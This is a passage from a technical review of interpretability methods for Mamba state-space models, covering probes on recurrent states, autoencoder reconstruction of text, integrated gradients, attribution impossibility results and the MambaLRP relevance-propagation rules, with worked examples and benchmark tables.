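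Wagh and Singh's own results contradict this explanation. SST-2 has nearly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a probe with a constant input would be right about half the time. The final state reached 79.0 percent, only 1.5 points below the patch method. This comes from a single training run, but chance can't explain beating a constant input by nearly 30 points on several hundred reviews. On STS-B, the final state did better than mean pooling. Wagh and Singh attribute the correlations there to noise, but with 1,500 pairs, a correlation of 0.281 is more than ten standard errors above zero. MRPC is uninformative because calling every pair a paraphrase would be right about 68 percent of the time.

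High cosine similarity also does not predict which method collapses. On STS-B, the patch vectors are more alike than the final states (0.9999 compared with 0.9992), but a probe on the patch vectors reaches 0.246 on CoLA. Measured similarity varies a good deal. For mean pooling, it averages 0.9966 on STS-B and 0.453 in a comparison of ten unrelated sentences.

Two vectors can be almost parallel and still be easy to tell apart. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number separates them. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. Wagh and Singh's probe begins with a layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each sentence's vector. It doesn't standardise each number across sentences, so the large part that all the vectors share remains. Wagh and Singh illustrate the collapse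 with two sentences whose state values begin −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0032 and −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0033. The third values differ only in the fourth decimal place, but that is a difference of about 3 percent.

Averaging over the state dimensions reduces every 16 numbers to one before they reach the probe. If a token writes 5 to one dimension and −5 to another, the average is zero, although the layer could recover the write with a readout vector of (1, −1). Rescaling the dimensions can also change the average without changing the function the layer computes.

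Padding is another possible cause. Programs that process sentences in batches often fill up the shorter ones with blank tokens. Wagh and Singh specify that the patch method and mean pooling ignore this padding, but they don't say whether the final state does. Their explanation refers to the state "after 128 tokens", the maximum length in this experiment, while most CoLA sentences have fewer than 20 words. If the blanks went through the recurrence, they would have overwritten much of each sentence, especially the short ones.

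Wagh and Singh suggest that the shared projection for B_t pushes all writes in nearly the same direction, and they leave the test to future work. The equations make this unlikely. A write to channel c and state dimension n equals Δ_c B_n u_c, so averaging over n gives Δ_c u_c times the average of B, which is the same for all channels. The direction across channels therefore depends on the step sizes and inputs, and B_t can only change the vector's length or sign at that token. (Over several tokens it also affects how much weight each one gets.)

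On CoLA, one kind of probe, with one way of scaling its inputs, failed to learn grammaticality from an averaged state. This is not evidence that the full recurrent state lacks the information. The other Mamba methods also did poorly on grammaticality, scoring roughly half as high as RoBERTa. A fair test would probe the full state, with its values standardised across sentences.

### Reconstructing the text

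In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole text from the state, rather than test for one property at a time. Their encoder was a frozen Mamba model with between 130 million and 1.4 billion parameters. After it read a passage, they copied its final states into a second Mamba model, the decoder, which they trained to write out the passage. They used 282 million tokens from the Pile, the text collection Mamba was trained on, and a separate decoder for each passage length from 4 to 256 tokens.

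They scored each reconstruction out of 100 by how many words it shared with the original. The smallest model scored 98.6 on passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 on 128 and 66.6 on 256. Larger models generally did better, especially on long passages.

The score for the shortest passages is weak evidence about the recurrent state, because Hossain and colleagues also copied the contents of each layer's short convolution, which stores its inputs for the last four tokens. A decoder could recover a four-token passage from those inputs alone. By the end of a longer passage, most of the words have left the convolution, so the decoder depends on the recurrent states.

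A token's omission rate is 1 minus the ratio of its count in the reconstruction to its count in the original. A word in the wrong place still counts as retained. In news text, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, at 50.8 percent for the smallest model and 22.7 percent for the largest. Among names, those of organisations had the highest rate, at 35.8 percent and 12.3 percent respectively.

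Other tests with the smallest model and passages of 256 tokens gave similar results. Mathematical exercises scored 41.6 and ordinary web text 69.7. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English scored 65.3. Random sequences of numbers scored only 0.5. When a passage consisted of one repeated token, the decoder usually produced the right token, but beyond four repetitions it failed to stop at the right point.

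Hossain and colleagues link these losses to the training data. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (words such as "the") occurred about 16,000 times. Omission rates were also higher for texts that were harder for the model to predict.

But the decoder is also a language model, so it can predict a missing "the" from the surrounding words, while a missing phone number has to come from the state. The decoder's predictions may therefore explain part of the gap between determiners and numbers. Running the same experiment with an untrained encoder would help separate this effect from what the encoder stored.

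A failed decoding is also ambiguous, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, because the decoder may be unable to read information that is in the state. The random numbers are an extreme case, since the decoder had learned from natural text. Lack of space probably doesn't explain the failure there. By the same count as before, a single layer of the smallest model can hold about 25,000 arbitrary tokens at 16 bits per number, and the test used 256.

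The evidence on position is inconsistent. Hossain and colleagues report that the decoder omitted words at the start of a passage up to six times as often as words at the end, in line with the exponential fading that Wang and colleagues measured. But according to the caption of the accompanying chart, there were more errors at later positions. Both could be true if the decoder, which writes from left to right, drifts out of alignment as it goes. In that case, error rates by position would partly reflect the decoder's drift and not just what the state retains.

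### When the answer depends on a query

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, kept the full recurrent state of two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, and compared probes under two conditions. The prompt contains a name followed by a list of many people and their phone numbers, and the model must return the named person's number. Because the name comes first, the model needs to keep only one entry, so the size of the state shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Accuracy still fell as the list got longer. Placing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long lists.

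For the probes, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions. They recorded each layer's recurrent state at entries after the right one and trained a linear probe per layer to identify the profession. With the extra word, the probes were more accurate and succeeded from much earlier layers. Yarden and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they don't store the answer properly, not because they can't retrieve it at the end.

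Low probe accuracy could mean that the model lost an entry or that it kept the entry among many others without singling it out. Suppose the state has Anna's profession in one dimension and Ben's in another. The answer is then always in the state, but a probe with fixed weights can't read the first dimension when the question is about Anna and the second when it is about Ben. The layer can, because its readout vector changes with the query, as in the recall mechanism of Koren and colleagues.

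A further experiment supports their account. When Yarden and colleagues took the step sizes of the answer's ten digits from the run with the extra word and put them into the run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the word. This evidence about how strongly the layers write the answer comes from changing the model.

They also trained probes to tell the right entry from the others, using the values at each entry's last digit. With the extra word, the probes could decode the distinction from the residual stream after one or two layers. Without it, probe accuracy took nearly ten layers to level off. The distinction emerged even later in the values from which the layers compute their step sizes, building up over about ten layers in both conditions. For several layers, the residual stream contains information that is not yet in the step sizes, so a probe on the residual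 stream would give a misleading picture of how the layers select what to write.

### Correlations under the name of strength

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct a model's internal values from a code in which few entries are active at once. The paper's autoencoder turns 768 values from Mamba-130M into a code of 230 entries. The paper then groups values into what it calls circuits and gives each group a "strength". This was 0.87 for groups found with the autoencoder, 0.82 for groups found with linear probes, 0.50 for groups specific to state-space models and 0.40 for groups that follow the order of the sequence.

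The strength figures, such as 0.82, seem to be correlations rather than probe accuracies. Mohan and colleagues say they identified these groups through "linear probe correlations", but they don't give a formula for strength. The value 0.87 appears again in a table of correlations, as the value for "activation strength", alongside 0.65 for a token's position and 0.45 for sparsity. They don't report a control task or a test accuracy that would make the figures comparable with other probing results.

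The highest correlation, 0.87 with the strength of the activations, may also be almost inevitable. An autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations it receives, so its code has to reflect how large they are. The correlation therefore doesn't show that Mamba tracks and uses that strength. The correlation of 0.65 with position is more informative, although a linear fit explains only 42 percent of the variance.

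Mohan and colleagues call the 768 values they analysed the hidden state, but 768 is the width of this model's residual stream. The recurrent state of a single layer is 32 times as large. Their figures seem to concern a block's input or output, so they can't be compared with results from the recurrent state.

The paper also tested the groups by copying their values from the model's run on one input into its run on another. The autoencoder's groups had an effect of 0.65 and the probe's groups 0.48, though the paper again doesn't define the scale. The autoencoder's groups ranked higher in both tests, which suggests that the autoencoder found values that matter more to the output. The paper's main result, that amplifying certain activations improves benchmark scores, rests on interventions of this kind and not on the probes.

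### Which token, and through which dimension

Even a perfect probe on the full recurrent state can't determine where the information came from. In the three-token example, the inputs 4, 2 and 1 lead to the same final state as the inputs 0, 4.067 and 0.992, so any probe on that state, linear or not, must make the same prediction for both. A probe for whether the first input was greater than 2 will be wrong for one of the two sequences. It may still score well on a dataset where the second kind of sequence is rare, because it has learned which histories are common.

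The same problem arises when the prediction is correct. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads the value 3 from the first state dimension for both sequences. The three tokens contributed 0.5, 0.5 and 2 to this value in the original sequence, and 0, 1.017 and 1.983 in the altered one.

Someone who has recorded the inputs and step sizes can recover these numbers by putting the probe's weight vector w in the place of C_i in the formula for implicit attention. Token j then contributes

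w Ā_i Ā_(i−1) ⋯ Ā_(j+1) B̄_j u_j

to the probe's score, and the contributions add up to the score apart from the constant b. This works for a linear probe on one layer's recurrent state. Like implicit attention, it holds the selective parameters fixed and so overlooks what a token erases.

The probe's weights don't identify the responsible dimension either. They depend on the choice of basis and on how the dimensions vary together. All 16 dimensions of a Mamba-1 channel receive the same input, each scaled by its own entry of B_t, so two dimensions with similar decay rates and similar entries will hold similar values. If the values are identical, the probe weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) give the same predictions, and which of them the probe learns depends only on the details of its training. A penalty on large weights would favour (1/2, 1/2), even if the layer's readout vector uses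 only one of the two dimensions.

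## What integrated gradients measure in a selective recurrence

Tracing a linear probe's score back to tokens requires holding the selective parameters fixed, and implicit attention has the same limitation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for any differentiable network that doesn't require this. It uses the full derivative to divide a change in the output among the inputs, so the attributions also include each token's effect on the step sizes, write vectors and readout vectors.

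### Adding up gradients from a baseline to the input

The method compares the real input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from x′ to x and records how strongly the output responds to each feature at every point:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

F is the output to explain, such as the score of the predicted word, and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. In a language model, the features are the coordinates of the tokens' embedding vectors. A token's attribution is the sum of its coordinates' attributions.

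A single gradient at the real input can miss an important feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although f is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. The gradient therefore violates an axiom they call sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Integrated gradients includes the slope between 0 and 1, so it attributes the full change of 1 to x.

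A stronger axiom, completeness, requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Integrated gradients satisfy it because of the chain rule. If we multiply each partial derivative at a point on the line by x_i − x′_i and add the products, we get the rate at which F changes along the line there, and integrating that rate from x′ to x gives F(x) − F(x′).

The third axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that without this axiom, the attributions may carry information about the architecture. Integrated gradients satisfies it because a gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Rescaling a Mamba layer's step sizes or changing the basis of its state therefore doesn't change the token attributions,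 as long as every output stays the same.

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking the total against F(x) − F(x′) and adding points if the two differ.

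Other paths from the baseline to the input also give complete attributions. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always gives two features equal shares when swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of uniqueness results, cautions that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

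### The path through a selective layer

An S4 layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs with constant weights, so the gradient is the same at every point on the path. With a baseline of zeros, each token's share is its input times its convolution weight.

A Mamba layer computes the write vector B_t and the readout vector C_t as linear functions of the input u_t, so halving the input halves both. The product of C_t, B_t and u_t then falls to an eighth, even before counting the change in the step size Δ_t. This is also why Vo and colleagues' equation for the first token contains a cube. At most points on the path, the recurrence therefore writes more weakly and forgets at different rates than it ever does on real text, and integrated gradients average the gradients from all these points.

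The three-token example shows the effect on the shares. Let each token have a strength s between 0 and 1 that multiplies both its input and its step size, with B and C constant. The final output is then

F = 4s₁² (2^(−s₂−2s₃) + 10^(−s₂−2s₃)) + 2s₂² (2^(−2s₃) + 10^(−2s₃)) + 4s₃²

The squares appear because a write is the product of an input and a step size. The powers of 2 and 10 show how much of an earlier write remains after the later steps. At the baseline, all three strengths and the output are 0, and the strengths rise together along the path.

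Halfway, the inputs are 2, 1 and 0.5 and the step sizes are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The output there is 1.685. The first state dimension still holds 35 percent of what token 1 wrote, compared with 12.5 percent at the end of the path. Token 1 therefore gets credit from many recurrences that forget it less than the real one does. Its share is

∫₀¹ 8α (2^(−3α) + 10^(−3α)) dα = 1.304

The same calculation gives 0.751 for token 2 and 2.969 for token 3:

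| Token | Share from the unrolled weights | Integrated gradients | Effect of skipping the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 1.304 | 0.504 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.751 | −0.016 |
| 3 | 4.000 | 2.969 | −1.376 |
| Sum | 5.024 | 5.024 | −0.888 |

The example also shows that the accuracy of the sum depends on the number of points. With five points, Sundararajan and colleagues' formula for the sum gives 1.351, 0.793 and 3.621, and the total is 15 percent too high. With twenty points, the total is about 4 percent too high. Multiplying the gradient at the real input by the input, without integrating along a path, gives 1.008, 0.684 and 6.503, which add up to 8.195 instead of 5.024.

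### Why the three calculations disagree

If the step sizes stayed at 1, 1 and 2 along the whole path, the output would be linear in the inputs, as in S4, and integrated gradients would give the unrolled weights, with shares of exactly 0.504, 0.52 and 4. The first two columns therefore differ only in whether the step sizes change with the tokens.

Integrated gradients and skipping both subtract what token 3 erases from its attribution, but in different amounts. Without forgetting, the three writes would add 8, 4 and 4 to the output, or 16 in all. Forgetting removes 10.976 of this. Skipping subtracts everything token 3 erases when all the tokens are at full strength, which is 5.376, more than the 4 it writes.

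All three tokens grow together along the integrated gradients path. When token 3 is weak, it erases little, and the state also holds little to erase. The method assigns most of each loss to the token whose write fades and the rest to the token that causes the forgetting. Token 3's attribution therefore falls by only 1.031, to 2.969.

All three calculations are correct for the change they describe. The unrolled weights and the skipping effects describe a change to one token in an otherwise intact sequence. Integrated gradients divides the change from an empty sequence to the full one among the tokens, and a token's share doesn't predict the effect of removing that token alone.

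Integrated gradients use the full derivative, so they can also give nonzero scores to tokens that erase without writing, which implicit attention scores as zero. If token 3 had an input of 0 and a step size that grew from 0 to 2 along the path, it would get −1.031, and tokens 1 and 2 would still get 1.304 and 0.751.

Choosing another path can reverse the ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input, satisfies the same axioms if a method may average over paths. For the three tokens, the Shapley values are 3.408, 1.148 and 0.468. Token 1 now has the largest share because it switches first in a third of the orders, where it adds 8 because no other token is present to erase anything. In another case where the two methods differ, Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one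 result seems somewhat subjective.

### Zero inputs in a real Mamba model

The example simplifies a real layer by setting the step size to zero when the input is zero. In Mamba the step size is always positive, and a zero input leaves it set by the bias. The layer then adds nothing to the state, but the old state still decays, so a sequence of zeros is not equivalent to having no tokens.

Suppose each step size in the example is half its final value when the input is zero and grows to its final value along the path. The output still goes from 0 to 5.024, but the shares become 0.831, 0.635 and 3.557. They lie between the earlier result and the unrolled shares because the step sizes change less along the path.

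Normalisation also complicates the path. A Mamba language model divides each token's vector by its root mean square before every block, with a small constant to prevent division by zero. Halving a word's embedding therefore barely changes the first block's input. The second block receives the halved embedding plus the first block's output at nearly full strength, and no word produces that mixture.

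The first block's input shrinks only near the baseline end of the path, where the embedding is small enough for the constant to matter. For example, with a constant of 0.00001 and an embedding whose mean square is 0.01, the normalised vector has 85 percent of its full length at α = 0.05. A program that uses 20 points takes its first gradient there, after most of the change in this vector has happened. Checking the total is therefore important in these models.

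### Choosing a baseline for text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a score near zero. They use a black image for image models and all-zero embeddings for text models, although all-zero embeddings, unlike a black image, don't correspond to a real input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which reach zero in the limit. This argument is weaker for Mamba because the normalisation before the first block removes most of the difference in norm.

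A padding token used as the baseline is in the vocabulary, but it can affect the hidden state unless the software masks it. The attributions then describe how the input differs from a sequence of padding tokens. If the model never saw padding in training, its response to that sequence has no particular meaning.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural such replacements are for two versions of Gemma-2b, a transformer. They counted an altered film review as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned version, at least 97 percent of reviews were out of distribution when important words were replaced with an unknown-word token, and at least 93 percent when they were replaced with mask tokens. Erasing the words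 had this effect on 20 to 81 percent of reviews, depending on the method used to choose the words. For the version fine-tuned on the task, none of these changes put more than 2.3 percent of reviews out of distribution. The same baseline can therefore be out of distribution for one model but not for another.

In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's main test, an attribution method selects words to mask, and a second language model replaces them to reverse the classification. A better method reverses it with fewer words masked. With the fine-tuned model and one of three rewriting models, reversing the classification of film reviews required masking 45.7 percent of the words when integrated gradients selected them, 44.6 percent when they were selected at random, and 33.5 percent when they were selected by the size of the gradient. Integrated gradients also did about as well as random selection on the other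 datasets. But the test used a baseline of zeros and only five points on the path, so the result may reflect a poor approximation as much as the method itself.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs propose training a model to treat a mask token as a missing word. The company's own transformer-based model, Steerling-8B, is trained to predict tokens hidden behind this mask, with the share of hidden tokens varying during training. They argue that using zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks measures how a model extrapolates to unfamiliar input, whereas a trained mask represents a missing word in a form the model has learned.

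They use the mask to remove one token at a time and measure the change in the output. This only requires a model trained on text with and without the mask. Integrated gradients also require points in between, where each token's embedding is a mixture of the word's and the mask's, and the training contains no such mixtures. A trained mask would give the path a sensible starting point, but the intermediate points would be as artificial as before.

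Sanyal and Ren adapt the integration path to the discrete embeddings of language models, as *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The baseline is easier to vary for image models. Kakati and Puhan average their explanations over four images of random noise and compare them with integrated gradients computed from matched references.

### Attribution to the recurrent state

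*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the formula to internal values. For a recurrent state, F is the model's output as a function of h_t, with everything that enters after token t held fixed. The zero state is a natural baseline because the model starts every text from it. In the middle of a text, though, the zero state is combined with later tokens and with other layers' states that reflect a full history.

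In the example, the state after the second token is (4, 2.4). With token 3 unchanged, a state of (0, 0) would give an output of 4, so the state accounts for the remaining 1.024. The output depends linearly on the state here, so the integral is trivial, and integrated gradients attribute 1 to the first dimension and 0.024 to the second. After the change of basis used earlier, the same state is (6.4, 1.6), and the attributions are 0.832 and 0.192. Both pairs add up to 1.024, so completeness holds in each basis and gives no reason to prefer either.

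This is consistent with implementation invariance, which compares networks that compute the same function of the same variables. A change of basis replaces the variables. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists a related property, affine scale invariance, under which attributions stay the same when individual variables are stretched or shifted and the baseline and model are adjusted to match. This property covers the rescaling that a Mamba-1 layer allows, but not the mixing of dimensions that decay at the same rate.

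The shares of the state also don't identify the tokens. The two input sequences that end in the same state, (4, 2, 1) and (0, 4.067, 0.992), get the same shares there, 3 and 2.024.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot settle

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed, for example whether a higher income would raise the chance of getting a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for sufficiently flexible models, attributions that are both complete and linear can do no better at this than random guessing.

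Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) have both properties.

For a function f of one feature, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′). If f rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the attribution is 1. It is also 1 if f rises from 0 to 1.5 and is falling as it passes through 1 at the input. The attributions are the same even though increasing the feature slightly would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second.

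The general proof uses the same freedom. Bilodeau and colleagues fix how the model behaves near the input and then adjust it between there and the baseline until the attribution takes any value they like. For every two local behaviours, there are therefore models that show each of them and share the same attribution. Any test that relies on the attribution alone must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

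where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of not reporting it when it is absent. A test that always detects the behaviour will also report it, for some model, when it is absent.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of its value, that the baseline lies outside this neighbourhood, and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the last condition. The theorem covers the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

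The proofs leave open whether real training produces models for which attributions are more informative, so the paper also reports experiments on trained networks, ten for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The experiments tested how well attribution methods could predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. A baseline with all features set to zero generally gave worse results than one with all features set to their minimum values.

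None of these networks was a state-space model, but the three-token example has the same problem. Token 3 gets a positive share of 2.969. Halving its strength, with the other tokens unchanged, lowers the output from 5.024 to 3.24. But reducing its strength to zero raises the output to 6.4, so no single number for token 3 could describe both effects.

Even where the theorems apply, the attributions still correctly divide the total change. Kakati and Puhan call completeness an accounting property that doesn't by itself establish causal validity. The theorems don't apply to linear models, such as a single Mamba layer with fixed selective parameters, where the attributions recover the model's behaviour exactly.

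Plain gradients also remain reliable for small enough changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and running the model each time. Their example has ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, and a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect, without false alarms, over 90 percent of the cases where a 5 percent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 percent.

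### Deletion and insertion tests

Most evaluations of attribution methods on images use deletion and insertion tests. Like Ali and colleagues' blackout test, the deletion test removes the most relevant pixels first, but it records the model's score for the predicted class instead of its accuracy. The result is the average height of the score curve, and a low value is good. The insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the most important features first, so a high value is good.

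Both tests use only the ranking of the features. In the three-token example, with skipping as the form of removal, the results are:

| Source of the ranking | Order of tokens | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled weights | 3, 2, 1 | 5.64 | 3.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 1, 2 | 4.30 | 3.85 |
| Skipping effects | 1, 2, 3 | 3.68 | 5.64 |

The skipping effects score best on both tests, as expected, since the tests also skip tokens. Integrated gradients comes second because it counts part of the forgetting, although its shares, unlike the skipping effects, add up exactly to the output.

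Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, ran both tests on two image classifiers, Vision Mamba and MambaVision, which combines Mamba layers with attention. For each model, they used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and set removed areas to zero. Saliency is the plain gradient. Kernel SHAP, RISE and HSIC all hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. LIMA, the paper's own method, divides the image into 49 regions and searches for the order in which to reveal them.

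| Method | Vision Mamba, deletion | Vision Mamba, insertion | MambaVision, deletion | MambaVision, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.279 | 0.194 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.091 | 0.232 | 0.107 | 0.220 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.295 | 0.360 | 0.203 | 0.235 |
| RISE | 0.201 | 0.535 | 0.142 | 0.294 |
| HSIC | 0.207 | 0.487 | 0.154 | 0.275 |
| LIMA | 0.083 | 0.696 | 0.057 | 0.368 |

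Integrated gradients has the second-best deletion score for both models and the second-worst insertion score, probably because it ranks individual pixels, while RISE and LIMA work with larger areas. Blacking out scattered pixels quickly spoils a photograph, whatever the model relies on, but restoring scattered pixels doesn't bring back a recognisable object. Replacing deleted pixels with black may also favour methods that use black as their baseline.

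This pattern probably has little to do with the recurrence, because Chen and colleagues also found it in other architectures. On ResNet-101, a convolutional network, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of all the methods, at 0.052, and the worst insertion score, at 0.148. LIMA's lead calls for some caution, because its search is designed to keep the model's confidence high on the regions it has revealed, which is close to what the insertion test measures.

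On Vision Mamba, integrated gradients took 1.3 seconds per image, using 80 forward and 80 backward passes. A single gradient took 0.13 seconds, and LIMA took 12.8 seconds. *MambaLRP* (2024) reports that integrated gradients improves on gradient times input in Mamba models but is less faithful and much slower than the paper's own propagation rules.

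## Relevance propagation rules written for state-space layers

Relevance propagation passes a model's output score backwards through the network. At each operation, a fixed rule divides the output's relevance among the inputs. If every rule passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, a property called conservation, the tokens' shares add up to the score.

For a weighted sum with no constant term, multiplying each input by its gradient gives shares that add up to the output. Gradient times input is therefore the simplest form of relevance propagation. In *MambaLRP* (NeurIPS 2024), Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues showed that this method fails at three operations in a Mamba block and wrote a new rule for each.

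### Three operations that break conservation

Gradient times input gives the wrong total relevance when an output doesn't grow in proportion to its inputs. The relevance scores add up to twice the output if it grows with the square of the inputs, and three times the output if it grows with their cube.

The SiLU function, z σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, is the mildest case. Its gradient times z is

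z σ(z) + z² σ′(z)

and the second term is surplus. At z = 1, SiLU returns 0.73 and gradient times input distributes 0.93. At z = −2, SiLU returns −0.24 but the method distributes +0.18, so even the sign is wrong. MambaLRP treats σ(z) as a constant, as Zimerman, Ali and Wolf did in their matrices, and this removes the second term.

In the selective recurrence, the surplus comes from the parameters that depend on the input. Even with fixed step sizes, the readout grows with the cube of the inputs, so the gradient-times-input attributions add up to three times the readout. In the three-token example, each write has only two factors that grow with the input, the input itself and the step size, so the method counts the output of 5.024 twice. It then subtracts 1.853 because longer steps also make the layer forget more, which gives the total of 8.195 found earlier.

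MambaLRP keeps the selective parameters at the values the layer computed for the given text. With square brackets for constants, the recurrence becomes

h_t = [Ā_t] h_(t−1) + [B̄_t] u_t

y_t = [C_t] h_t

The old state and the new write now share the relevance of a state dimension in proportion to what each contributed to it. In the example, token 3 gets 2 of the 3 units of relevance in the first dimension. The remaining unit goes back to the state after token 2, where tokens 1 and 2 share it equally. With the second dimension included, the totals match those from the unrolled weights. Within one recurrence, MambaLRP amounts to implicit attention times input, but it does not need to build the table of weights.

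The gate makes gradient times input count its output twice. If the token output is 2 and the gate value is 3, the product is 6, and gradient times input gives 6 to each factor. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, so each factor gets 3:

y = 0.5 z_A z_B + 0.5 [z_A z_B]

Here z_A is the token output and z_B is the gate value. Since the gate depends only on the residual stream at the current token, half of the relevance reaching each gated product returns to that position without passing through the recurrence. This may bias the maps towards recent tokens.

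The normalisation between blocks also needs a rule. Scaling a token's vector barely changes the normalised result, so gradient times input would give shares that sum to almost zero. MambaLRP adopts an earlier rule for transformers, which treats the divisor as a constant.

In code, these rules mean marking the chosen factors as constants and running gradient times input once. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the total relevance with the output scores for Mamba-130M and Vision Mamba. The totals from plain gradient times input were far from the scores, while those from MambaLRP were close. The remaining gap is relevance assigned to bias terms in the linear and convolution layers, which don't belong to any token.

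*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for individual tensor operations instead of for one architecture. These rules cover all 3,421 nodes in the computation graph of Mamba-130M, but this coverage doesn't show whether the resulting relevance map is faithful.

### How MambaLRP performs

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews, Medical BIOS contains short biographies of people in five medical occupations, and Emotion contains tweets that express one of six emotions. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For images, they used Vision Mamba and ImageNet.

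They ran the deletion test in both directions, with the most relevant features first and then with the least relevant first. The faithfulness score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. A random ranking scores about zero, and higher is better. The text columns below are for the smallest model:

| Method | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
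| Gradient times input | 0.078 | 0.200 | −0.039 | −0.787 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.377 | 1.661 | 0.486 | 1.808 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.857 | 1.296 | 0.453 | 1.808 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.657 | 2.228 | 0.242 | 0.389 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 1.190 | 3.126 | 0.513 | 2.003 | 2.676 |
| Propagation with the normalisation rule only | 0.877 | 2.217 | 0.673 | 3.079 | 2.548 |
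| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 3.906 | 0.989 | 3.523 | 4.715 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Its score on Emotion is identical to that of integrated gradients, which may be a copying error in the published table.)

MambaLRP also has the highest score in all eight comparisons on the larger models. Gradient times input and SmoothGrad do badly on these models. On Emotion, with 2.8 billion parameters, they score −1.533 and −4.228, which means they rank the words worse than chance. Integrated gradients stays positive in all eight comparisons and scores 4.314 on Emotion with the same model size, above Mamba-Attribution at 3.849 but below MambaLRP at 5.637.

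The comparison probably understates how well two of the competing approaches perform. Integrated gradients used only 30 points on the path, which may be too few for a recurrent network. The check of the totals covers only gradient times input and MambaLRP. The attention methods used implicit weights for the recurrence alone, not the extended weights that had done better on the same image classifier.

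MambaLRP also runs quickly. On Mamba-130M with the fast GPU routine, it took 0.031 seconds per biography, compared with 0.034 for gradient times input and 0.974 for integrated gradients. Without that routine, the three methods took 0.43, 0.76 and 22.8 seconds respectively, and Mamba-Attribution took 2.7. Like other gradient methods, MambaLRP stores the network's internal values for the backward pass, so its memory use grows with text length.

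To see which rules matter, they replaced one at a time with the ordinary gradient. They also tried another conserving rule for the gate, which treats the gate value as a constant, as LaTIM does:

| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradient for SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Ordinary gradient for the gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate value as a constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
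| Ordinary gradient for the selective recurrence | 0.577 | 0.144 |

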